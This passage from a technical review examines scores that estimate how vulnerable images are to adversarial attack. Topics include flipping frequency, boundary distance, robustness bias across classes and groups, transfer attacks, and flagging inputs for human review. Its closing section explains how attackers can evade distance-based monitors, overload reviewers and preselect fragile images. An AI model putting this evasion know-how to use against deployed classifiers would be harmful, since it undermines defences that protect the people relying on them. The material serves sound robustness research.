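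That is sensible if a bad result on either measure makes an image vulnerable, but the linear classifier at the end of the previous section is a counterexample. Its score was low + high − 4, and its three images, (6, 0), (3, 3) and (3, 6), were 1.41, 1.41 and 3.54 from the boundary. The normalised distances are 0, 0 and 1. Only the first image keeps its label without the high frequency, so the reversed frequency scores are 1, 0 and 0. All three combined scores are therefore 0, even though the third image is two and a half times as far from the boundary as the others. In a large dataset few images score exactly 0 or 1 on either measure, but a low score on one can still outweigh a high score on the other. An image with a normalised distance of 0.9 and a frequency score of 0.05 gets 0.09, less than an image with 0.1 on both.

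The rescaling also lets one outlier change the balance between the two measures. If the distances in a dataset are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.1, they become 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 1 after rescaling. Most images then have a tiny normalised distance, and because the harmonic mean depends mostly on the smaller value, distance almost alone determines their combined scores. Without the outlier, the first three distances would become 0, 0.5 and 1, and frequency would count for much more. Using ranks instead of raw values would avoid this.

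### Flagging predictions for human review

Nayak and colleagues used the combined score to decide when a person should check a prediction. They divided the images into two groups with K-means clustering, which assigns each score to the nearer of two centres. With a single score per image, this sets a threshold halfway between the two group averages. For example, scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 form groups with averages of 0.2 and 0.75, so the threshold is 0.475. The model answers for images in the "trust" group and alerts a person for those in the "non-trust" group. The threshold depends on how the scores are spread and doesn't account for how many errors are acceptable or how many images people have time to check.

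They judged the system by what they call flagging accuracy:

$$\text{flagging accuracy}=\frac{\text{wrong predictions in the non-trust group}}{\text{all images in the non-trust group}}\times 100$$

| Model | Attack used to estimate distance | Distance alone | Flipping frequency alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | PGD | 23.5% | 29.8% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | DeepFool | 32.7% | 29.8% | 36.2% |
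| ResNet-18, ordinary | PGD | 8.6% | 11.7% | 12.4% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | DeepFool | 11.5% | 11.7% | 13.9% |
| VGG-11, ordinary | PGD | 10.2% | 14.3% | 17.6% |
| VGG-11, ordinary | DeepFool | 12.2% | 14.3% | 14.6% |

The combined score performs best in all six settings, but its lead over flipping frequency alone is as small as 0.3 percentage points, and the table has no repeated runs or error bars. Its lead over distance alone is 3.8 to 11.7 points with PGD but only 2.4 to 3.5 with DeepFool, which, unlike PGD, searches for a short perturbation. This suggests that frequency partly makes up for poor distance estimates. DeepFool fell far short of the best attacks in the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, so the lead might shrink further with better distance estimates.

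The text of the paper also says that the method flags nearly 77% of incorrect predictions on average, about 10% more than with distance alone. The six combined results in the table average 21.7%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The 77% is probably recall, the share of all errors that are flagged, whereas flagging accuracy is precision, the share of flagged images that are errors. The project page of Nayak and colleagues supports this reading, since it has separate headings for flagging precision and flagging recall. Both figures can be correct. For example, if a model makes 60 errors on 1,000 images and the system flags 330 images that include 46 of those errors, recall is 77% and precision is 14%.

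Precision is hard to interpret without the model's error rate, because flagging images at random gives a precision equal to that rate. Nayak and colleagues don't give the overall error rates of these networks. Huang and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 misclassified about 5.6% of CIFAR-10 test images, and their adversarially trained one misclassified about 18%. If the rates here were similar, the best precisions of 13.9% and 36.2% would be about 2.5 times and 2 times those of random flagging. The adversarially trained network would then have the higher precision mainly because it makes more mistakes.

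### The missing softmax baseline

The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to flag predictions whose highest softmax probability is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested this method in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. For a CIFAR-10 network with an error rate of about 5%, the AUROC for telling errors from correct predictions was 93%. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds, was 43%, against 5% for random flagging.

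The combined score can be compared with the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is high when the model spreads probability over several classes. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) used entropy to flag images for a ResNet-18 that made 708 errors on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. One rule accepted 84.82% of the images, with an error rate of 2.05%, so the 1,518 rejected images must contain about 534 of the 708 errors. That is a recall of 75% and a precision of 35%, about five times the network's error rate. The combined score's precision was 12.4% to 13.9% for the ordinary ResNet-18 of Nayak and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the networks are different and Gogulapati trained only one, but the gap is large. Entropy also takes one pass through the model, while the combined score takes an attack and up to 33 passes for the filtering.

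Adding a second signal doesn't always help, either. When Gogulapati combined softmax confidence and entropy with the distance from an image's features to the average features of its predicted class, the AUROC for detecting errors fell from 92.35% to 88.14%. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) explain that such additions often fail because most feature-based scores measure how well an image's features separate the classes, which softmax confidence already reflects. They found one useful addition, a measure of how typical the remaining part of the features is for the predicted class. According to *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), no widely used method beat a softmax baseline across a range of realistic causes of failure.

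A more basic problem is that flagging accuracy measures mistakes on unaltered images, not successful attacks. Suppose the system flags ten images. The model misclassifies two, classifies seven correctly but would fail on them after a tiny perturbation, and is robust on the last. Flagging accuracy is only 20% because the seven fragile images count as false alarms, even though a measure of vulnerability should find them. Nayak and colleagues' project page also compares the combined score with attack steps, but that comparison has the weaknesses of step counts. A direct test would attack every correctly classified image within a fixed budget and measure how well the score separates images where the attack succeeds from those where it fails, as Ngnawé and colleagues later did for the logit margin.

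### Choosing images for distillation

Nayak and colleagues used the score in their last experiment to choose training images for knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". The teacher was an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and the student a MobileNet-V2, a network designed for phones. To save time, they trained the student on only 100, 120 or 150 CIFAR-10 images per class, 2% to 3% of the training set. They chose the images at random, by shortest distance to the teacher's boundary, or by highest combined score. The table gives the student's accuracy at two temperatures. The temperature controls how much the teacher's probabilities are evened out before the student copies them.

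| Images per class | Temperature | Random | Closest to the boundary | Highest combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 27.06% | 24.19% | 41.63% |
| 100 | 8 | 25.42% | 23.40% | 36.65% |
| 120 | 30 | 37.48% | 24.34% | 44.64% |
| 120 | 8 | 22.98% | 20.90% | 44.52% |
| 150 | 30 | 46.10% | 22.87% | 50.38% |
| 150 | 8 | 41.59% | 24.92% | 50.73% |

The combined score beats random choice by 4 to 22 points in every row. The size of the gain is uncertain. With random images at a temperature of 8, accuracy fell when the number of images rose from 100 to 120, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs.

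The gain may have come from distance alone. A high combined score requires a large distance, so this method selects easy images, while the rival method selects the hardest ones. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) studied which examples to keep when shrinking a training set. It derived a theory for a simple linear classifier and confirmed the main prediction with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Keeping the hard examples near the boundary is better when data is plentiful, but keeping the easy ones is better when data is scarce, because the model first has to learn the rough outline of each class. With 100 images per class, easy examples should work better. To find out whether frequency added anything, Nayak and colleagues would have needed to test the images farthest from the boundary.

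They also applied the flagging system to the students. With 100 images per class, the combined score raised flagging accuracy from 74.0% to 75.83% for the student trained on random images, and from 73.41% to 75.94% for the student trained on images near the boundary. These accuracies are far higher than the earlier 12% to 36%, but at a temperature of 30, the first student misclassified 73% of the test images and the second 76%. Flagging images at random would therefore have worked almost as well for the first student and equally well for the second.

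### How filtering bounds the distance

The two halves of the combined score also overlap, because a filter that changes the prediction gives an upper bound on the boundary distance. With *x*≤*k* again standing for the image with only its lowest *k* bands, the bound is

$$d_2(x)\le\left\|x-x_{\le F(x)-1}\right\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i\ \text{removed}}a_i^2}$$

The *aᵢ* are the removed DCT coefficients, and the equality holds because the DCT preserves L2 length. If the filtered image falls slightly outside the valid pixel range, the bound applies to the distance without pixel limits.

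When the flipping frequency is high, the filter has removed only a few of the finest bands. These usually contain little energy, so a small change flips the prediction and the boundary must be close. The two measures therefore tend to agree, and frequency partly acts as a second, cruder estimate of distance in the combined score.

The estimate is often very crude. If the removed detail has a typical size of 0.03 per pixel value, its length over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is 0.03 × √3072, or about 1.66, far more than the median distance of about 0.13 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Brendel and colleagues. Filtering also gives no lower bound on the distance, because an image that keeps its label through severe filtering may still be very close to the boundary in some direction that the filter doesn't follow.

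Using the band number alone omits the most informative part, which is the L2 length of the content removed. For example, removing band 28 might change the labels of two photographs, but remove a length of 0.1 from a clear sky and 2 from gravel. The sky photograph is certainly vulnerable at the usual L2 budget of 0.5, while the gravel photograph may or may not be. They have the same flipping frequency, so the combined score treats their frequency reliance as equal. Recording the removed length would need no extra passes and would give a number in the same units as the distance.

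### When frequency adds information

Given the overlap, it is unclear whether frequency can add anything once the distance is known. For example, suppose a linear classifier in DCT coordinates has the score *g* = *L* + 3*H*, where *L* is the low-frequency coefficient and *H* is the high-frequency one, and the label changes when *g* falls below zero. The images (*L*, *H*) = (4, 0) and (−2, 2) both score 4. The weight vector has length √10, so both images are 4/√10 ≈ 1.265 from the boundary.

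| | Image (4, 0) | Image (−2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 4 |
| Boundary distance (L2) | 1.265 | 1.265 |
| Shortest perturbation | (−0.4, −1.2) | (−0.4, −1.2) |
| Score after removing *H* | 4 | −2 |

Only the second image changes its label when the filter removes *H*, so it would look much more vulnerable than the first under both flipping frequency and the combined score. But the same perturbation takes both images to the boundary, and an attacker would need an L2 budget between 1.2 and 1.3 to succeed on either.

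For any classifier, the exact distance in the right norm fully determines an input's robustness to an attacker who searches perfectly, so no second score can improve on it. Frequency can help only if the threat is something other than a small arbitrary perturbation, the attacker is limited in some further way, or the distances are inexact.

Blurring, JPEG compression and shrinking an image are a different kind of threat. They remove fine detail and may change the image by far more than the usual budget. In the example, the filter moves the second image by 2, well beyond its boundary distance, and leaves the first image unchanged. Flipping frequency is a natural score for this kind of damage.

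An attacker might also be limited to certain frequencies. In 2021 Maiya and colleagues restricted PGD to single DCT frequencies or, in other tests, to one of 16 equal bands. For such an attacker, the matching score is the boundary distance within the band, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured it, rather than flipping frequency. In the example, both images are 4 from the boundary if the attacker can change only *L* and 1.33 if only *H*, though only one of them depends on its high frequency.

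Distances are inexact for all large networks. If an attack overestimates the distance of (−2, 2) as 2.4, the filter corrects this to at most 2. A second estimate can also improve the ranking when its errors differ from those of the first. This is probably the best argument for the combined score, and it is consistent with the larger gains with PGD distances. But it implies that frequency compensates for a weak attack, and running a stronger attack may work better.

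### Texture and transferred attacks

A later score draws on the same two ideas but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about fine detail. In *OTI*, Liang, Liu and Pun (2026) use an image's object texture intensity to rate how easy it is to attack. They find the main object, apply a filter that responds to edges and texture, and average the absolute response inside the object over the whole image. The score doesn't use the target model. They report that images with small objects and weak texture are the easiest to attack. They argue this is because these images lie closer to the boundary and have less fine detail to withstand middle- and high-frequency perturbations.

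Unlike Nayak and colleagues, they tested their score against attack success. They compared how often attacks succeeded on the images with the lowest texture scores and on randomly chosen images. Most of the attacks were transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it against another.

Liang and Pun (2026), in *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, then increased the high-frequency content of images directly, sharpening them before the attack by adding back a multiple of their fine detail. This reduced the success rate of transferred attacks that aimed to cause any mistake by 12.7% on average, and reduced that of attacks aimed at a specific wrong class from 10.7% to 4.1%.

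The linear example shows how this can happen while reliance stays high. Sharpening (−2, 2) into (−2, 3) raises its score from 4 to 7 and its boundary distance from 1.265 to 2.21. The label still depends entirely on *H*, so the flipping frequency is unchanged.

One of their measurements gives some support for using frequency reliance to score robustness against transferred attacks. The average of the perturbations computed on ten classifiers pointed partly against the image's own fine detail, with a cosine similarity of about 0.2 in magnitude (0 would mean no relation). The part of an attack that works on many models therefore acts a little like a blur. An image such as (−2, 2), which loses its label when blurred, might be more exposed to such an attack than (4, 0), even at the same boundary distance. Neither study measured flipping frequency, so this is untested.

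Scores based on image content may also not carry over to other kinds of model. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) uses 200 photographs to test an attack on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Nine features of the photographs, including texture and the energy in different frequency bands, did not usefully predict which photographs the attack would succeed on.

### Consistency under small changes

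Flipping frequency is one of a wider group of scores that measure whether a prediction stays the same when the image is altered slightly. The most thorough comparison of such a score with softmax confidence is Kalita and Singh's *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026). They made six mild changes to each image: a rotation of 2 degrees, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, weak noise, a weak blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of two numbers: the share of the six changes that leave the predicted label the same, and one minus the average change in the top probability.

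They first proved how the logit margin limits such label changes. Let *m(x)* be the margin, *c* the predicted class and Δ the change in the logits. For another class to overtake *c*, the fall in *c*'s logit and the rise in the other's must together cover the margin. So whenever the label changes,

$$m(x)\le|\Delta_c|+\max_{j\neq c}|\Delta_j|\le\sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

With logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and −1 for ship, the margin is 1. The label can change only if the logits move a distance of at least 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is how far they move if the cat logit falls by 0.5 and the dog logit rises by 0.5.

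The inequality holds for any change to an image, including the removal of a frequency band. The label after the change depends on the original logits and on how the change moves them. A single pass gives the original logits, so extra passes on changed images can help detect errors only if the logits move differently for correct and incorrect predictions that start with the same logits. Kalita and Singh tested this on 84 runs with pretrained networks by grouping images with similar margins. Within the groups, the size of the movement separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

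As this result suggests, consistency was worse than softmax confidence at finding errors on clean images. For convolutional networks with a fixed, pretrained feature extractor, consistency had an AUROC of 81.9%, compared with 87.6% for softmax confidence, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. The gap was smaller for 14 networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, which Kalita and Singh also attacked with PGD. The next table gives the AUROC for both tasks on these 14 networks. "Feature movement" is how far the six changes move the features just before the final layer.

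| Score | Finding errors on clean images | Attacked or clean, 2/255 | Attacked or clean, 4/255 | Attacked or clean, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 92.0% | 37.0% | 10.5% | 2.3% |
| Consistency score | 90.4% | 82.9% | 80.0% | 72.6% |
| Feature movement | – | 91.4% | 93.6% | 88.8% |

Softmax confidence does worse than guessing on attacked images because PGD makes the model very confident in the wrong class. Consistency still works because mild changes to the image often undo part of the attack. When a genuine cat image and a perturbed dog image have the same logits, the model's predictions for them then change differently under these mild changes, so consistency can add information beyond the logits.

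An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, but the attack then succeeds less often. Kalita and Singh added a term to PGD that rewards keeping the same prediction under the six changes, and tested it on four of the networks at 8/255. With a moderate weight on this term, the attack still succeeded 86% of the time, and the detector's AUROC fell from 76% to 67%. With a large weight, the AUROC dropped to 5%, but only 9% of the attacks succeeded. They tried only this one adaptive attack, and a better one might evade the check while succeeding more often.

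Two of the six changes, blur and JPEG compression, mainly remove fine detail, so they are the closest to flipping frequency. JPEG compression moved CIFAR-10 images only half as far as the brightness change, but it altered 21.7% of the pretrained convolutional networks' predictions, compared with 2.8% for brightness. Blur was the most useful single change on noisy images, where a score based on blur alone found errors with an AUROC of 87.8%, compared with 75.3% for the logit margin. However, the benefit of combining consistency with confidence mostly disappeared when the combination had not been trained on labelled images with similar noise.

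Kalita and Singh did not test flipping frequency itself. Their clean-image results make it doubtful that the flagging system of Nayak and colleagues would beat softmax confidence, but their attack results suggest that a filtering test could help recognise images that someone has already altered. Predicting which unaltered images an attacker could exploit is a different task, and no one has yet compared flipping frequency, boundary distance and the logit margin on it.

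## Which inputs, classes and groups are easiest to attack

Scoring every input in a dataset shows which ones are fragile. Fragile inputs tend to cluster in certain classes, and sometimes in photographs of certain groups of people. An attacker who can choose a target will look for the weakest one.

### Robustness bias

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call such clustering robustness bias. A classifier has it if the inputs in one group lie significantly closer to a decision boundary, or farther from one, than the other inputs. For each group *P*, they calculate the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that lie farther than *τ* from the boundary:

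$$I_P(\tau)=\frac{\#\{x\in P:\ \hat{y}(x)=y\ \text{and}\ d(x)>\tau\}}{|P|}$$

This is the group's robust accuracy at a budget of *τ*. In their toy example, two classifiers are 100% accurate. The first has robustness bias because an attacker with a certain budget can fool it on 70% of one group and 30% of the other. The second does not, because the same attacker can fool it on 30% of each group.

To avoid choosing one budget, they also plot this share for every *τ* and compare the areas under the groups' curves. Each area equals the group's average boundary distance, with misclassified inputs counted as zero, so a group can score badly just because the model makes more mistakes on it. An average can also hide fragile inputs. Distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7 have the same average as four distances of 0.5, but an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can fool the model on three inputs in the first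 group and none in the second.

Nanda and colleagues tested 151 groups from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two sets of face photographs, Adience and UTKFace. They estimated boundary distances with DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack for five convolutional networks. The two attacks agreed on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 708 of 755 comparisons.

For UTKFace, the networks classified each face into one of five age groups. Photographs of Black people and of people aged 40 to 60 were less robust in all five networks, while those of Asian people and of children under 15 were more robust. For people aged 15 to 25 or over 60, the result depended on the network. Nanda and colleagues show these gaps as colours in heat maps, so their direction is clearer than their size. Differences in accuracy may also explain some of the gaps, since the networks misclassified about 30% of the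 faces.

### Class gaps after adversarial training

In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), Han Xu, Xiaorui Liu and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with adversarial training, then attacked both using PGD with a budget of 8/255. The table shows error rates for the two hardest and two easiest classes. The last column is the share of images that the adversarially trained network classified correctly before the attack but incorrectly after it.

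| Class | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, under attack | Added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% | 47.9% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% | 39.5% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% | 34.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% | 28.2% |

Under attack, the error rate for cat images is 48.4 percentage points higher than for car images. More than half of that gap, 28.7 points, is there without any attack. Cat images are closer to the boundary than car images, but the difference in robust accuracy exaggerates how much closer.

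The ordinary network had no gap between classes under attack, because PGD fooled it on every image. Nanda and colleagues still found gaps in ordinary networks because they measured distances, which can differ between classes even when they are all below 8/255.

Han Xu and colleagues explain the widening gap with a model of two classes, one more spread out than the other. In a one-dimensional example with invented numbers, the easy class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the hard class has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The classifier is a single threshold, and the attacker can move any point by 1. Ordinary training puts the threshold at −0.34, where the average error is lowest. Adversarial training minimises the average error under attack, which moves the threshold to 0.24, closer to the hard class.

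| Threshold | Easy class, no attack | Hard class, no attack | Easy class, under attack | Hard class, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 (ordinary) | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| 0.24 (adversarial) | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% |

Adversarial training lowers the average error under attack from 25.3% to 23.0%, but it raises the hard class's error both with and without an attack. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, adversarial training made every class more robust at 8/255, though it helped cats the least.

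*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found gaps between classes across many datasets, architectures and training settings, and attributed them partly to some classes having similar features. Giving the weaker classes more weight in training narrowed the gaps but reduced overall accuracy or robustness. The survey by Xiong and colleagues also links robustness to how far apart the classes are and how densely the examples fill each class, but notes that researchers have no standard way to measure the separation on real datasets.

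Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) compare 22 robust models in *GF-Score*. They score each image by the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class, multiplied by √(π/2), or zero if the model misclassifies it. They describe this score as a guaranteed lower bound on the L2 boundary distance. But a probability margin can't guarantee a distance unless something limits how fast the probabilities change, as Asante and colleagues' construction showed for logits. The class averages are therefore better read as measures of confidence.

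Cats had the lowest average score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dogs had the lowest in the other four. The difference between the best and worst class tends to grow with the overall score, so Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models treat classes less equally. Their figures also support the opposite conclusion. The next table compares two of the models. The Gini coefficient measures inequality relative to the average, and zero means that all classes score the same.

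| Model | Overall score | Worst class | Best class | Difference | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin, wide network with extra data | 0.526 | 0.335 (cat) | 0.654 (automobile) | 0.319 | 0.105 |
| Engstrom, 2019 | 0.126 | 0.024 (dog) | 0.258 (truck) | 0.234 | 0.327 |

The Augustin model has a larger gap between its best and worst class scores than the Engstrom model, but its worst class scores higher than the Engstrom model's best. The ratio of best to worst class score is two for the Augustin model and eleven for the Engstrom model. Among the five ImageNet models, too, the one with the highest overall score has the lowest Gini coefficient.

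### What carries over between models

If vulnerability came mainly from the input and not from the model, different models would rank the same inputs in a similar order.

Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, tested this with ordinary changes instead of attacks. They made copies of each image, randomly rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to 3 pixels in each direction. An image's neighbour accuracy is the share of these copies that the model classifies correctly. For 60% of CIFAR-10 images, neighbour accuracy differed by less than 0.2 between any two of three architectures. The figure was 76% for a set of clothing images and 81% for photographs of house numbers. Much of the fragility therefore carried over from one architecture to another, although images that are easy for every model inflate the agreement.

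They also found that fragile images lie near the boundaries between classes. For each image, they divided the distance between its features and the centre of its own class by the distance to the nearest other class centre. A ratio near 1 means the image lies about midway between two classes. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average ratio was 0.80 for images with a neighbour accuracy below 0.75 and 0.56 for the rest. The ratio compares distances between features and does not measure boundary distance in pixels. Misclassified images also usually count as fragile here, and they would lie closer to another class anyway.

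Robustness bias also depends on training history. Nanda and colleagues found that after one pass through the face photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet already had robustness bias, while a network trained from scratch had almost none. Across all five pretrained networks and all datasets, the direction of the bias after one pass matched the final direction in more than 80% of comparisons.

### Source images and transferred attacks

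Whether an attack transfers between models also depends heavily on the image. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) used 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven models all classified correctly. For each of three attacks, they computed adversarial versions of every photograph on each model and tried them on the other six, giving 42 transfer tests per photograph. The L-infinity limit was 38/255, more than nine times the usual limit for ImageNet.

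Attacks on a photograph transferred about 14 times out of 42 on average, but 585 photographs averaged fewer than five transfers and 1,743 averaged more than 25. Such extreme counts would be very rare if the choice of photograph made no difference. Ordinary noise or a change in contrast changed at least one model's prediction for about half of the photographs, and attacks on these photographs transferred much more often.

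Ozbulak and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of 1,000 photographs and found that the transfer rate differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between sets. This is the study's best-known figure, but it is less informative because chance produces a range of about this size. A success rate near 50%, measured on 1,000 images, has a standard error of 1.6 points, and the highest and lowest of 10,000 results lie nearly eight standard errors apart. Two random sets would typically differ by only about 2 points. The risk of a misleading comparison is larger when researchers don't pick their images at random.

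Researchers can find groups of fragile photographs without running all these attacks by using the ratio of the second-highest to the highest softmax probability, which takes one pass through a model. This ratio had correlations of 0.42 to 0.58 with the number of transfers and −0.54 to −0.66 with the size of the smallest successful perturbation. These correlations are moderate, and too weak for judging a single photograph reliably.

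### Predicting attackable images for an unseen model

In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) trained a predictor to identify images that are easy to attack on an unseen model. They call an image attackable for a model if the smallest successful L-infinity perturbation is below 0.05, and robust if it is above 0.39. An image is universally attackable if it is attackable for every model in a chosen set.

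They used three ordinary networks to train the predictor and kept a fourth, a wide ResNet, for testing. For each of the three, they measured perturbation sizes with the fast gradient sign method and trained a small network to predict whether an image was attackable from its features. To score a new image, they averaged the three predicted probabilities. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the average identified attackable and robust images for the fourth network better than softmax confidence did.

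The predictor worked for weaknesses that the models shared. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), which applies the method to text, reports that the image version did not identify images that could be attacked only on the unseen model. This fits the finding by Crawford and colleagues that many small-budget attacks exploit a flaw in one trained network, since such flaws cannot be inferred from other networks.

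The labels also depend on a weak attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the threshold of 0.05 is about 13/255, which is larger than the 8/255 at which PGD fools ordinary CIFAR-10 networks on practically every image. With a strong attack, nearly all the images would count as attackable. Raina and Gales found that different attacks rank images in a very similar order, so a stronger attack may not change the ranking much, but the thresholds would have to change.

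### Predicting how long an attack will take

A score can also predict how much computation an attack will need. In *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, Jingyao Xu, Wang and Lu (2026) studied attacks that make the object detector YOLOv8s miss people. The attacker knows the whole model and succeeds if at least one person in the image goes undetected.

Their score, Quad-CLEVER, uses only the clean image. For each detected person, let *g* be the logarithm of the detector's confidence minus the logarithm of its detection threshold. The person disappears when *g* reaches zero. If *b* is the length of the gradient of *g* and *κ* is the curvature in the direction in which *g* falls fastest, then after a move of length *r* in that direction

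$$g(r)\approx g-br+\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa r^2$$

Setting this to zero gives the estimated distance:

$$r=\frac{2g}{b+\sqrt{b^2-2\kappa g}}$$

With *g* = 1 and *b* = 2, the estimate is 0.5 if the curvature is zero and 0.67 if it is 1.5. When the curvature exceeds 2, the approximation never reaches zero, so the formula has no real solution. The image's score is the smallest estimate among the people in it. CLEVER needs gradients at many random points, but this version needs only one gradient and one more calculation for the curvature.

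Jingyao Xu and colleagues then counted how many steps each attack needed. For PGD, the rank correlation between score and step count was 0.975 on road scenes from BDD100K and 0.922 on EventPed, a harder set of pedestrian images. For TOG, an attack on the detector's confidence that an object is present, the correlations were 0.607 and 0.701, respectively.

The PGD correlations are so high partly because the steps were tiny. If each step has an L2 length of 0.005, 100 steps in one direction cover 0.5, so the step count roughly measures distance. In GAIRAT, by contrast, four steps could use up the whole perturbation budget.

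An attacker can also use the score to divide a fixed amount of computing among images. Giving more steps to the harder images raised PGD's success rate on BDD100K by 3.45 percentage points over an equal division, but lowered it on EventPed by 0.41 points. An attacker who needs only one success can start with the lowest-scoring images.

### An attackability score for human-readable concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts that people can understand, such as "curved beak", and then chooses a class using only those concepts. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) defines an input's attackability as one divided by the smallest L2 change to its concept values that alters the predicted class. A high score means the input is close to a boundary in concept space. The step from concepts to class is usually linear, so the distance has an exact formula.

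The experiment used 15 bird species and 312 concepts, each with a value from 0 to 1. Training included a term that rewards larger distances.

| Weight of the new term | Accuracy | Average attackability | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 2.196 | 0.46 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 0.070 | 14.30 |
| 0.1 | 61.6% | 0.000 | 4,249.58 |

Sridhar highlights a distance of over 4,200 and an accuracy loss of about 2%, but these come from different rows. A distance of 4,200 is also impossible for this model if it is measured in concept space, because two sets of 312 values between 0 and 1 can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the nearest boundary were 4,200 away, the model would predict the same species for every bird, so it could not be 61.6% accurate on 15 species.

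As with ordinary features, the ranking in concept space may also differ from the ranking by boundary distance in pixels.

### Sending fragile inputs for review

A system could answer robust inputs automatically and send fragile ones to a person or a slower check. Zhong and colleagues built two detectors to find images that models misclassify after rotations and shifts. One predicts fragility from an image's features. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, it caught 3,844 of about 5,070 fragile test images and wrongly flagged 764 others. Softmax confidence caught only 1,218 and wrongly flagged 206, but the researchers tested it at a single cut-off, and a stricter one would have caught more.

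The feature-based detector flagged 46% of the images, far too many for people to check in most systems. When fragility was defined more narrowly, as a neighbour accuracy below 0.5, the detector flagged 20% of the images but missed almost half of the fragile ones.

The other detector makes 15 rotated and shifted copies of an image and flags it if the model's predictions for them vary too much. It was more accurate, catching 4,714 fragile images with 257 false alarms. This is partly because it runs the same kind of test that defines fragility. It can't flag an image if the model gives all the copies the same wrong label.

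Whether a review helps depends on why the input needs one.

| Input | Model's answer | What a review can do |
|---|---|---|
| Clean but fragile | Correct | Confirm an answer that was already right |
| Clean but misclassified | Wrong | Correct the answer |
| Already attacked | Usually wrong | Correct the answer and perhaps identify the attack |

A clear photograph of a cat may lie 1/255 from the model's decision boundary. A reviewer will agree with the model that it shows a cat, so checking it wastes time. Softmax confidence already finds ordinary mistakes with little compute, so fragility scores are more useful before deployment, when engineers can still collect more data for a weak class or train the model differently.

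Review can also affect groups unequally. In the toy example of Nanda and colleagues, a threshold at the attacker's budget would flag 70% of one group and 30% of the other, even though the classifier is right about everyone. If a flag means a delay or a refusal, most of the people affected are in the first group.

### Attackers who know the score

With exact distances, a monitor could catch every successful attack within the budget. Suppose an attacker turns a correctly classified image *x* into *x + δ*, which gets a wrong label. Subtracting *δ* restores the original label, so

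$$d(x+\delta)\le\|\delta\|\le\epsilon$$

The attacked image is therefore within *ε* of a boundary, so a monitor that rejects all such images will reject it. But the monitor will also reject every fragile clean image. For the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, these fragile images, which the model classifies correctly, make up at least 18% of all clean images.

An attacker can also use the monitor to cause unnecessary refusals. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can't cause an image 12/255 from the boundary to be misclassified, but can move it to within 4/255 of the boundary, where the monitor refuses it. Enough of these images would overwhelm the reviewers.

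In practice, the monitor can only estimate the distance. A proven lower bound is safe because it never exceeds the true distance, so the monitor still refuses the input. Distances found by an attack or inferred from logits or features can be too large. As with the logit margin, the attacker can then raise the score with any budget left after crossing the boundary, and fragile clean images leave the most budget.

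Attackers who can choose their images need only one that works. In the adaptive test by Kalita and Singh, the attack that best evaded the consistency check succeeded on only 9% of images. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with 50 images would still have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Ozbulak and colleagues warned in 2021 that attackers could use fragile images to get past defences. Their probability ratio is easy to compute on any similar model, and the predictor of Raina and Gales requires no access to the target, so an attacker can pick promising images before sending any.
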